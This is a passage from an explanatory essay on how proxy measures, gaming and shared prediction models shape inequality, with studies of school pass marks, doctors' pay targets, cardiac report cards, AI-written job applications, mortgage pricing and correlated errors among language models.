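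Lowering a pass mark does not always help weak pupils, because pupils also decide how hard to work. North Carolina relaxed its high-school grading scale and cut the pass mark from 70 to 60. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study in which pupils who were already doing well got better grades, while weaker pupils' grades did not improve and they missed more school. The gap between the two groups on the ACT, a college admissions test, widened over three years. A pupil who expects to score 65 has much more reason to work when the pass mark is 70 than when it is 60. A low pass mark can therefore lead teachers to focus on weak pupils but also lead some of those pupils to work less.

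Pass marks still vary widely. Bellwether's *Proficiency Confusion* compares 22 American states and territories and finds that the same level of eighth-grade mathematics performance would count as proficient in six of them but not in the other 16.

### Studies that found no triage

Matthew Springer examined three years of scores for 300,000 pupils in an unnamed western state. His results contradicted the claim that struggling schools were favouring pupils just below the pass mark at the expense of the lowest and highest scorers (Viadero, 2007, *Study Finds No ‘Educational Triage’ Driven by NCLB*). Dee and Jacob (2009) estimated that the federal No Child Left Behind law (NCLB) had raised fourth-graders' average mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations by 2007, with gains among both the weakest and the strongest pupils. They did not find similarly broad, consistent gains in reading or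 among eighth-graders.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the pass mark was for students to reach. Chicago had a demanding state standard and a very disadvantaged student population, so a large group had almost no chance of passing. In a state with an easier standard or fewer children far behind, the same incentive would give schools a reason to help almost every child who was not already proficient.

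Results also depend on which test a study uses. Dee and Jacob used a national test that had no consequences for individual schools. If teachers mostly taught pupils near the pass mark how to do well on the state test, as Jennings and Sohn believe, a national test would show little of the triage. *Accountability, inequality, and achievement*, another study of a large urban district, found that pressure from the law was associated with higher scores on the state mathematics test but lower scores on a separate test outside the accountability system.

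The studies also measure slightly different things. Triage concerns who gets the largest share of extra effort. If schools increase their total effort enough, pupils at every level can gain even when those near the pass mark gain most, so improvement among the weakest pupils does not rule out triage. In Chicago, though, the weakest pupils did not improve, which is harder to reconcile with the law's stated purpose.

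Using several pass marks reduces the problem, because almost every pupil is then near one of them. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, tested this experimentally in Tanzanian primary schools. One scheme paid teachers for pupils who passed any of several proficiency levels. The other ranked pupils against one another in a tournament, which in theory gives teachers more reason to attend to every pupil. Both schemes raised scores at all levels of initial learning, so the tournament's theoretical advantage made little difference to who gained.

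### Targets based on growth

A school can also set each pupil a separate target that depends on earlier scores. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2021), in *A Quantitative Framework for Analyzing the Distributional Effects of Incentive Schemes*, compared such targets with a single pass mark. They used North Carolina records from before the federal law to predict how each pupil would score without it. After the law took effect, pupils predicted to score near the pass mark beat their predictions by the most, and the gains were smaller for pupils predicted to score further above or below it. Class sizes and the assignment of teachers and pupils to classrooms had not changed in a way that would explain this pattern, so the economists attributed it to teachers' effort.

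They then built a model of how teachers divide their effort and used it to simulate other targets at the same total cost.

| Change to the incentive scheme | Average effort | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| A higher pass mark for everyone | Rises | Widens |
| Larger bonuses for low-performing pupils | Rises by 0.05 standard deviations | Variance falls by 7.8% |
| A separate growth target for each pupil | No sacrifice needed | Inequality falls by up to 90% |

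Growth targets give teachers a reason to devote similar effort to every pupil, and equal gains leave the variance formula's first term, Var(A), unchanged. Most of the fall behind the 90% figure is therefore more likely to be in the extra spread that a high pass mark creates than in the differences that pupils bring with them. This would also explain why, in the simulations, a single pass mark below the 40th percentile can do better than growth targets if equality is given enough weight. A low mark concentrates help on weak pupils, whereas growth targets share it among all pupils.

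Growth targets depend on how the test scale treats different levels of knowledge. In an article for VoxEU, Neal and Schanzenbach point out that knowledge has no natural scale, so ten points may be easier to gain at one level than at another. Teachers would then have a reason to favour pupils who can gain points more easily. Regression to the mean also affects growth targets. An applicant who scored 70 on the admissions test could expect to gain 11 points on a second attempt, and a teacher judged on raw growth would get credit for that gain. A fair target therefore has to compare the second score with a predicted score rather than with the first score.

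A growth target may bring back a pass mark, but for the school instead of the pupil. North Carolina paid staff a bonus if their school met its growth target. Ahn inferred teachers' effort from their absences, and found that it was greatest when the bonus was in doubt and low when the school was almost certain to win or lose it. A school far from its target then gets less effort from its teachers, as a pupil far from the pass mark does.

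Growth targets are still better than a common pass mark for limiting gaps between schools. Under a common pass mark, a teacher in a poor area has to achieve much more than one in a rich area to escape sanctions, which makes jobs in poor areas less attractive. Neal and Schanzenbach cite research from North Carolina in which schools with many low achievers lost more of their teachers after the state introduced accountability in 1996. That system combined pass marks with growth targets, so the growth targets did not prevent the losses.

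### Paying British family doctors

In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors' practices for meeting quality targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Many of its indicators set a standard for each patient and capped the payment once a certain share of a practice's patients met it. A patient with high blood pressure met the standard if their latest reading was 150/90 or lower. Payment began when a quarter of a practice's patients with high blood pressure met the standard, and stopped rising at 70%.

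These two rules affect spread differently. The limit for patients gives doctors more reason to treat someone slightly above 150 than someone at 190 who is unlikely to get below it. Under the ceiling for practices, a practice at 60% can earn more by improving, but one already at 75% cannot. If practices in poor areas start with lower scores, the ceiling should help close the gap between areas.

That gap narrowed over the scheme's first three years, according to *Effect of financial incentives on inequalities in the delivery of primary clinical care in England* (Doran and colleagues, 2008), which followed more than 7,000 practices. In the first year, the median practice in the least deprived fifth of areas provided 86.8% of the care that the indicators covered, compared with 82.8% in the most deprived fifth. By the third year, the medians had risen by 4.4 and 7.6 percentage points respectively,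 reducing the gap from 4.0 points to 0.8.

Practices with low initial scores improved most, which regression to the mean can produce on its own. But regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the narrowing gap between rich and poor areas, because Doran and his co-authors grouped practices by deprivation, not by first score. Scores approaching 100% don't fully explain the narrowing either, because the relative gap in missed care also shrank. The most deprived practices at first missed 30% more of the required care than the least deprived, but only 9% more by the third year.

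The improvement is less certain for two reasons. The scheme had no control group, and practices in poor areas might have caught up without it. Doctors could also exclude patients who refused treatment or for whom it was unsuitable. A practice that treats 80 of its 100 patients scores 80%, but if it excludes ten of the untreated patients, its score rises to 89% without any change in care.

Evidence that the scheme improved health is much weaker. *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension in the United Kingdom* (Serumaga and colleagues, 2011) found no detectable effect on blood pressure control, strokes, heart attacks or deaths. Treatment had been improving before the payments began. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality in the UK* (Ryan and colleagues, 2016) compared UK death rates with those in other rich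 countries. Deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted fell by about 4 per 100,000 people relative to the comparison countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both results concern averages, so they don't show whether the health gap between rich and poor areas narrowed. Even a real effect would have been hard to detect. If the care behind an indicator prevents one death for every 50 patients who receive it over ten years, narrowing the gap in recorded care by 3.2 percentage points would prevent about one death for every 1,600 patients in poor areas over the decade. The scheme did narrow the gap in recorded care, but there is no good evidence that health followed.

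### Cardiac report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. These report cards put pressure on surgeons to avoid a rate that would mark them as poor performers. Surgeons could do so by operating better or by turning away patients who were likely to die.

In a hypothetical group of 100 heart patients, 80 are fairly healthy and 20 are very sick. With surgery, 2% of the healthier patients and 10% of the sicker ones die. Without it, the rates are 3% and 20%. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average. If they refuse the sicker group, the death rate after surgery falls from 3.6% to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.6. The difference between the two groups' death rates grows from 8 percentage points to 18.

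The states adjusted their figures for patients' risk to remove this incentive. But a surgeon can notice signs of frailty that the adjustment formula omits, and operating on patients with those signs can still worsen the surgeon's published record.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with report cards and in states without them, before and after publication. They used patients' hospital spending in the year before admission to judge how ill they were. After publication, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients. They also studied everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons could not select who was in this group. In this wider group, the report cards led to more spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. Patients and hospitals became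 better matched, but this benefit did not make up for the harm in the years studied.

Hannan and colleagues (1994) found a more favourable result in New York's own records. In *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, they reported that risk-adjusted deaths after surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, while the recorded risk of the patients rose. Surgery may well have become safer, but hospitals reported their patients' risk themselves, and more thorough recording can make the same patients look sicker. The records also covered only people who had the operation, so the death of a patient whom surgeons refused would not affect the published rate.

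## When people can work on the measure itself

The people an institution scores can also act to raise their own scores. A pupil can pay for coaching, a borrower can open extra credit accounts, and a job applicant can polish a letter. This gaming raises the proxy without raising the target value, and its effect on the spread depends on who can do it easily.

### The cost of an extra point

Suppose a person's score is P = V + g, where g is the number of points they add by gaming. Each point earns them b, but adding g points also loses them cg²/2, so each further point loses them more than the last. Their net gain, bg − cg²/2, is largest when g = b/c.

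If c is the same for everyone, everyone adds the same number of points. The average score rises, but the ranking, variance and reliability stay the same. If the scores decide only who gets a fixed number of places, each person gives up b²/(2c) and the same people get the places.

Now let costs differ, and write k for 1/c, so that g = bk. If k is independent of V, then

Var(P) = Var(V) + b²·Var(k).

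Let V be normal with variance 1. Half the people have k = 1. The other half have k = 0, which means they cannot game the score. Var(k) is therefore 1/4. The table also shows what happens if a school admits the top tenth by score.

| Gain per point, b | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability | Admitted, of those who can game | Admitted, of those who can't | Mean V of the admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
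| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.2 | 20% | Under one in a million | 1.40 |

Doubling the stakes from b = 2 to b = 4 cuts reliability by more than half but hardly changes the ability of the admitted pupils. With normal errors, a reliability of 0.2 would have reduced their mean V to 0.78. Their ability changes little because people who can game the measure already hold almost every place at b = 2 and still compete with one another on ability. The half of the population who cannot game it therefore lose nearly all their chance of admission, although the school loses a fifth of its advantage over random selection.

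If gaming became equally cheap for the other half, everyone would add the same number of points and the reliability would return to 1.

### Muddled information

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse a more general version. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. A high score may reflect either. As the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

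In the main example in Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, a person chooses an action x to maximise

s·η̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ,

where s is the stakes, η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, and η̂(x) is the estimate of η that observers form when they see x.

Gaming partly limits itself because the reward depends on this estimate. Employers who know about gaming give each point less weight, so an extra point earns less. Suppose employers in the half-and-half example weight each point by the score's reliability, so that b = s·r. Reliability then falls to 0.5 only when the stakes reach 4, and to 0.2 only when they reach 20.

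An employer can do better still by promising to use the score less than its reliability justifies. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) analyses this strategy. With stakes of 4 in the example, the best weight to promise is about 0.42 rather than 0.5. Applicants then game the score less, its reliability rises to 0.59, and the average squared error of the employer's estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The promise is hard to keep because, once applicants have acted, the employer would gain by raising the weight to 0.59.

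Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more observers see people's actions can leave the existing observers less well informed. If employers began asking for the school's entrance test scores, for instance, families would have more reason to pay for coaching, and the school could learn less from the test.

Evidence from Brazil complicates the theory. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for the country's top universities. High-income students outscored low-income students by more on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for it. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at college.

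Both results can hold if the people who can game also tend to have a higher V. Suppose they average half a point above the mean and everyone else half a point below it, while Var(V) is still 1 and the test has an ordinary error with a variance of 1. The squared correlation between score and V is 0.50 without gaming. It rises to 0.57 when b = 1, then falls to 0.50 when b = 4 and 0.41 when b = 8. Gaming makes the score depend more on which group a person belongs to, which helps to predict V when b is small, but a large b outweighs the differences in V within each group.

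Higher stakes can therefore widen the gap between rich and poor while making the score a better predictor. A university that cares only about prediction would then have no reason to discourage coaching.

### Who loses when costs differ

An institution that expects gaming can raise its cut-off to compensate. Suppose the school wants every pupil with a V of at least 120. A place is worth $1,000 to each family, and a point of coaching costs richer families $100 and poorer families $200. Richer families will buy up to 10 points and poorer families up to 5.

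A cut-off of 130 sorts richer pupils correctly but rejects poorer pupils whose V is between 120 and 125. A cut-off of 125 sorts poorer pupils correctly but admits richer pupils whose V is between 115 and 120. Any cut-off in between produces some of both errors, and any cut-off outside this range is worse. Separate cut-offs would remove the errors, but schools are often unable or not allowed to treat the groups differently.

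Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern always holds when decisions rest on a single score. However an institution weighs wrongful admissions against wrongful rejections, its best cut-off wrongly admits only members of the group with lower gaming costs and wrongly rejects only members of the group with higher costs. They extend the result to decisions based on several features when costs are linear. Costs in this sense can differ even when the fee is the same, since a poorer family may find it harder to spare the money.

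Which error the institution prefers depends on how costs change as the score rises. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size with evenly spread scores and proportional costs, and an institution that minds both errors equally. If each extra point costs more than the last, the best cut-off classifies everyone in the advantaged group correctly, and all the errors are wrongful rejections of disadvantaged people.

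In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not they actually spend it. They prove that this burden always rises when an institution becomes more accurate by raising its cut-off to counter gaming.

The burden also falls unequally. If two groups of qualified people have the same features but one pays κ times as much to change them, then

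gap in burden = (κ − 1) × burden on the cheaper group.

When the school raises its cut-off from 120 to 130, a richer pupil with a V of exactly 120 needs $1,000 of coaching to get in. A poorer pupil with the same V needs $2,000 of coaching, which is more than the place is worth. The gap also grows with the cut-off when both groups face the same costs but the qualified members of one group look less qualified on paper.

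Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the lending cut-off increased the gap in burden. The researchers observed the difference in scores but assumed the cost of raising a score, so the exercise does not measure how much borrowers actually spend.

### A subsidy that harms the people who receive it

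Hu and colleagues prove that trying to help the disadvantaged group by paying part of its gaming costs can leave some members of both groups worse off and benefit only the institution.

In one example, scores run from 0 to 1. Before anyone games the score, qualified members of the advantaged group score at least 0.4, and those in the disadvantaged group score at least 0.3.

| | No subsidy | Institution pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs |
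|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified people admitted | Advantaged group, 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Qualified people rejected | None | Disadvantaged group, 0.3 to 0.348 |

The subsidy makes the two groups more alike, which lets the institution set a stricter cut-off, and the stricter cut-off raises disadvantaged applicants' costs by more than the subsidy lowers them. A disadvantaged applicant who starts at 0.35 gets in either way, but the amount they pay for gaming rises from 47% of what the place is worth without the subsidy to 99% after the subsidy has covered its share.

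The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. Hu and colleagues give two more examples. An institution can avoid the problem by offering the subsidy without changing its cut-off. In some cases, the institution and both groups would all prefer that nobody could game the measure.

Subsidising real improvement has better effects. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models an institution that recommends actions that would improve an applicant's case. A subsidy lowers the cost of these actions but not the cost of manipulation. For a given set of recommendations, a larger subsidy increases the share of people who improve and never increases the total cost to applicants.

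### When the cost was the signal

In the school test, the score would measure ability if everyone found it equally easy to game. Other measures are informative only because some people can raise their scores more easily than others. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, an action with no value to the employer can still distinguish able workers from others if able workers find it easier.

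In the gaming model, for example, the quality of a tailored cover letter is g = bk, with no V term, so the letter is informative only if k rises with V. A tool that gives everyone the same k would restore the school test's reliability but make the letter useless.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they responded to the particular job. Click records showed how long applicants spent reading the post and writing.

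| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade of proposals | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of grades | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completed job, per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The proposals' grades spread out, partly because some applicants used AI and others did not, but employers could no longer use the differences to tell who would do the job well.

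Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer got higher grades on the proposals they spent longer on, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully. Time spent still predicted success in 2024, but employers cannot see how long a freelancer spent. Among proposals written with an AI tool that the website introduced in April 2023, those that took longer had lower grades.

This is a comparison over time, and other things changed as well. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and Galdin and Silbert could observe only the website's own AI tool, which produced 14% of later applications. But the timing supports their explanation. Proposals began to matter less for hiring soon after ChatGPT's release, and less still once the website had its own tool.

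### Hiring without letters

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without written proposals to isolate the effect of losing the signal. They inferred each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job from the price and effort the freelancer chose.

| Change in the chance of being hired | Cheapest fifth of freelancers | Most expensive fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|
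| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% | −19% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% | +14% |

Able freelancers tend to have slightly higher costs (the correlation between ability and cost is 0.19). Without proposals, employers rely more on price, which puts able freelancers at a disadvantage. If able freelancers had been cheaper instead, competition on price would have preserved much of their advantage.

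Average wages fall by 5% in the simulation, and freelancers as a whole lose 4% of their surplus, meaning their gains from the market after costs. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages make up for less able workers. These figures probably overstate the effect of AI so far, because the simulation removes proposals completely and offers no substitute, while proposals in 2024 still had more than half their earlier value to employers.

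### Machines that read machine-written applications

Employers also increasingly use language models to screen applications, and these may favour applications written by particular models. Starting from 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found evidence that models can favour résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones by humans or other models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), writer models produced cover letters of 350 to 400 words from a CV and a job description, all signed "Alexis" to hide the applicant's gender. AI evaluators preferred the letters of certain models, regardless of the candidate's quality.

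Such preferences again make the measure easier for some people to game than for others. An applicant who happens to use the model the screener favours gets unearned points, while an equally able applicant who uses another model, or none, does not. If many employers used the same screener, the same applicants would lose out each time.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models employers who know that applicants differ in their ability to manipulate. As this ability varies more across applicants, every possible screening rule loses information. In the half-and-half example, too, information is lost because k varies, and its average has no effect. A tool that everyone uses equally well would therefore harm a test less than one that only some people can use well.

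### Checks and other signals

Some institutions are starting to ask for work that is harder to generate with AI. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites press reports about the decline of cover letters, colleges that use oral exams, and a publication that accepts pitches only by phone. These reports show that replacements exist, but not how common they are or whether they select better candidates. An oral exam may also reward confidence or a familiar accent, so it can create inequalities of its own.

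Skill with AI may itself become a signal. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports a hiring experiment in which claiming AI skills helped candidates even when nobody had verified the claim. Certificates helped conventionally disadvantaged candidates most, and recruiters for creative jobs were more sceptical. Employers who want people who use AI well can still learn something useful from a letter that shows how well the candidate can game the measure.

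Checking some applicants directly can make the measure more reliable, mostly by deterring gaming. In the half-and-half example with b = 4, suppose the institution gives a random half of the applicants a test that reveals V exactly. If people game as much as before, reliability rises only from 0.2 to 0.25, because half of those who game still keep their four extra points. But if they expect the test, each point of gaming raises their score by only half a point on average, so they add two points instead of four, and reliability rises to 0.57.

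*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific papers. In its model, a researcher divides effort between getting the science right and making the paper look good. Reviewers properly check a share q of papers, and γ measures how well polish works on the rest. Once (1 − q)γ exceeds the return on the first bit of real scientific effort, a self-interested researcher puts no effort into the science. AI writing tools raise γ, and a surge in submissions lowers q. The paper describes collapse as the default outcome, but this depends on its assumption that the capacity for checking stays fixed while submissions and AI tools keep growing. It proposes using AI to check more papers.

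### Fairer or only more random?

Generated letters bring the hiring chances of able and less able freelancers closer together. Over many jobs, the extra randomness would even out total earnings, as a yearly lottery for places does, though the letters don't make the reward for any single job more equal.

Whether this is fairer depends on what the old signal measured. If good letters mostly reflected expensive schooling or fluent English, a tool that writes well for everyone would remove an unfair advantage. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* cites research in which simpler, non-generative writing assistance led to more hiring by making résumés clearer. Such help lets people show abilities they already have, so it can reduce error without destroying the signal.

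The evidence from Freelancer.com for greater fairness is weak. Before ChatGPT, employers paid for proposals that engaged with the job, but Galdin and Silbert found no statistically reliable evidence that they paid for general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills. In their simulation, removing the proposals changed the gap in hiring rates much less between groups that employers could already tell apart, such as by country or reputation, than between more and less able workers, so it did little to help disadvantaged groups catch up.

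The proposals had a correlation with ability of only 0.55, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.30. Even so, if proposal quality and ability were both normally distributed, freelancers with the top tenth of proposals would have averaged almost one standard deviation above the mean in ability. Based on Galdin and Silbert's estimates, that difference was worth about $50 on jobs that typically paid around $110.

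Able newcomers probably have the most to lose. About 71% of the freelancers who applied before ChatGPT had never won a job on the site, so they had no track record there. The characteristics employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. If employers can't trust cover letters, an able newcomer can do little except offer a lower price.

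## Prediction scores shared by many institutions

When cover letters stopped being informative, the hiring chances of able and less able freelancers became more similar. A proxy that becomes more informative has the opposite effect. Lenders, employers and hospitals increasingly act on predicted outcomes, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and better predictions widen the differences in the prices people face. If many institutions use the same prediction, the differences in people's total opportunities widen too.

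### Why better predictions lie further apart

Let Y be 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and let X be everything the lender knows about the borrower. The lender's prediction is E[Y|X], the share of borrowers with the same X who default. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into parts between and within groups, as in the earlier example of incomes in two towns:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

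The first term on the right is the variance of the predictions, and the second is the average variance among borrowers who look the same to the lender. Better information does not by itself change who defaults, so the left side stays fixed, and any decrease in the second term increases the first by the same amount. The average prediction also stays the same, so some people's predicted risk rises while others' falls.

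Suppose half of all borrowers have a 2% risk of default and half have a 10% risk. A lender who cannot tell them apart predicts 6% for everyone. The variance in defaults is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and the lender's predictions explain none of it. If the lender learns to separate the two groups, the variance of the predictions rises from zero to 0.04² = 0.0016. This is less than 3% of the variance in defaults, but one group's predicted risk is now five times the other's.

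The lender sets interest rates according to the predicted risk of default, p. If it pays 3% for its money, recovers nothing from defaulters and just breaks even, it charges a rate R at which (1 − p)(1 + R) = 1.03. Everyone pays 9.6% when the groups are pooled. When the lender separates them, the safer borrowers pay 5.1% and the riskier ones 14.4%. With a cruder model that puts 80% of each group in the right category, borrowers classed as safer would pay 6.8% and those classed as riskier 12.4%.

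Better prediction can also increase or reduce the number of people who get a loan. If the legal maximum interest rate is 12%, everyone can borrow when lenders pool the groups, but only the safer half can when lenders separate them. If the maximum is 8%, nobody can borrow when lenders pool the groups, but the safer half can borrow when lenders separate them.

This is consistent with the school example, where a perfect test reduces the standard deviation of raw scores from 15 to 12 but raises the standard deviation of the school's best estimates of ability from 9.6 to 12. Good predictions are shrunken estimates like these, and a better test needs less shrinking. The rule holds only for calibrated predictions, meaning that 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% really do default. Adding random noise to predictions would also spread them out, but the lender would know no more than before.

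### Interest rates on American mortgages

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, measured the effect with records of 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They compared two models for predicting which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on their payments within three years. The older type, a logit model, adds up weighted characteristics such as income and credit score and converts the sum into a probability. The newer type, a random forest, averages many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. The researchers fitted both models to 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest.

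The random forest explained about 3.2% of the variation in default, compared with 2.8% for the logit model. The economists then calculated which borrowers competitive lenders would accept under each model, and at what interest rate. The results below are from the 2020 slides that preceded the 2022 article in the *Journal of Finance*. Average rates are in percentage points above or below the market average.

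| Borrowers | Accepted, logit → forest | Average rate, logit → forest | Standard deviation of rates, logit → forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% → 93.3% | −0.108 → −0.123 | 0.274 → 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% → 91.1% | −0.083 → −0.090 | 0.296 → 0.356 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% → 86.4% | −0.031 → −0.008 | 0.333 → 0.414 |
| Black | 77.7% → 79.3% | 0.022 → 0.060 | 0.365 → 0.461 |

Access to loans became slightly more equal, but interest rates spread further apart. The gap between the average rates of Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, or from about $210 to $300 a year on a loan of $200,000. The spread of rates within each group was larger than this gap under both models, and it grew by 18% for Asian borrowers and 26% for Black borrowers. Newly accepted borrowers account for only part of the increase, because the standard deviation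 also rose, from 0.31 to 0.37, among Black and Hispanic borrowers whom lenders would accept under both models.

A flexible model can hurt a group even if it has no data on who belongs to it. Suppose the true risk of default curves upwards at both ends of some characteristic, and the old model fits a straight line. The line understates the risk of people at the extremes, so a group with more people there loses when the lender switches to a model that fits the curve. The flexible model might also use other characteristics to infer a borrower's race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. They found little sign of it. Adding race to the logit model produced less than a tenth of the improvement that came from switching to the random forest.

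These prices are simulated on the assumption that lenders compete fully and rely on the model. Even the better model may measure some groups poorly. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that widely used credit scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, so lenders may still pool reliable borrowers in those groups with risky ones.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

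The law of total variance applies to the outcome the model predicts, called the label. If the label is a poor proxy for the target, a model that predicts the label more accurately can spread people's scores further apart while ranking them wrongly on the target.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to identify medical need, but it predicted future health costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores at the same level of illness. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

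Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $700 on patients in group B. A simple program predicts $850 per condition for everyone, so it ranks a group B patient with six conditions ($5,100) above a group A patient with five ($4,250). A more accurate program accounts for the difference in spending and correctly predicts $4,200 for the group B patient and $5,000 for the group A patient, which ranks the sicker patient second.

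Obermeyer's team found this problem when they compared patients with the same score and saw that the Black patients had more chronic illness. Checking predictions against the label would not reveal it.

Default is a better label for a lender than cost is for a hospital, because a lender loses money when a borrower stops paying. Most of the extra spread in mortgage rates may therefore reflect real differences in risk. But charging risky borrowers more would also make them more likely to default, because a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. Fuster and colleagues estimate that the raw relationship between interest rates and default is about 1.7 times the causal effect, which means that more than half of the raw relationship is causal.

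### Ten employers and one score

Suppose ten employers each accept 30% of the same applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance of getting no offer is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If all ten use one score with the same cut-off, 70% of applicants get no offer and the other 30% get ten.

The average is three offers in both cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two employers' decisions, then

variance of offers = 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 + 9ρ).

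The variance is 2.1 when decisions are independent and 21 when they are identical.

Complete independence is an unrealistic comparison, though, because competent employers should agree somewhat. Suppose each of the ten gives its own test of the same ability, with a reliability of 0.5 and independent, normally distributed errors. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.5. About 25% of applicants get no offer, and the variance is about 8.1, even though the employers share only an interest in ability.

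When institutions share a test, they all repeat its errors. An applicant whose ability is one standard deviation above the mean has a 40% chance of failing any one of these tests. If ten institutions use separate tests, the chance that all of them reject her is about 1 in 10,000. If they share one test, the chance is 40%. Sharing a test also removes second chances for weaker applicants. Someone one standard deviation below the mean has a 34% chance of at least one offer with ten separate tests, but a 4% chance with one shared test.

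### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Employers can make the same errors even if they use different models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that models built from the same components tend to fail the same people. They found that sharing training data made outcomes more alike, but results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied deployed models and again found that the same cases tended to succeed or fail across models. Improving individual models mostly did not reduce this overlap. Dermatologists' errors partly predicted which skin images the models would get wrong, which suggests that some cases are hard for both people and models.

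In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined language models on a much larger scale. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
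| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than the last column implies. But pairs of models agreed more often than other pairs if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture, and more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. An employer that switches to a rival company's best model may therefore not get an independent assessment.

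The same study had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The average correlation between two models' errors, measured against human ratings, was about 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from the human ratings, because a mistake in a human rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used one of the language models, chosen at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms shared a single model, 75% would get none. The leading models in this experiment date from 2024, so it doesn't measure how correlated current systems are.

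### Four million job applications

Until recently, researchers had no data on whether the same applicants failed at many real employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics screened all the applicants with online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each employer, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Most employers had their own models, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

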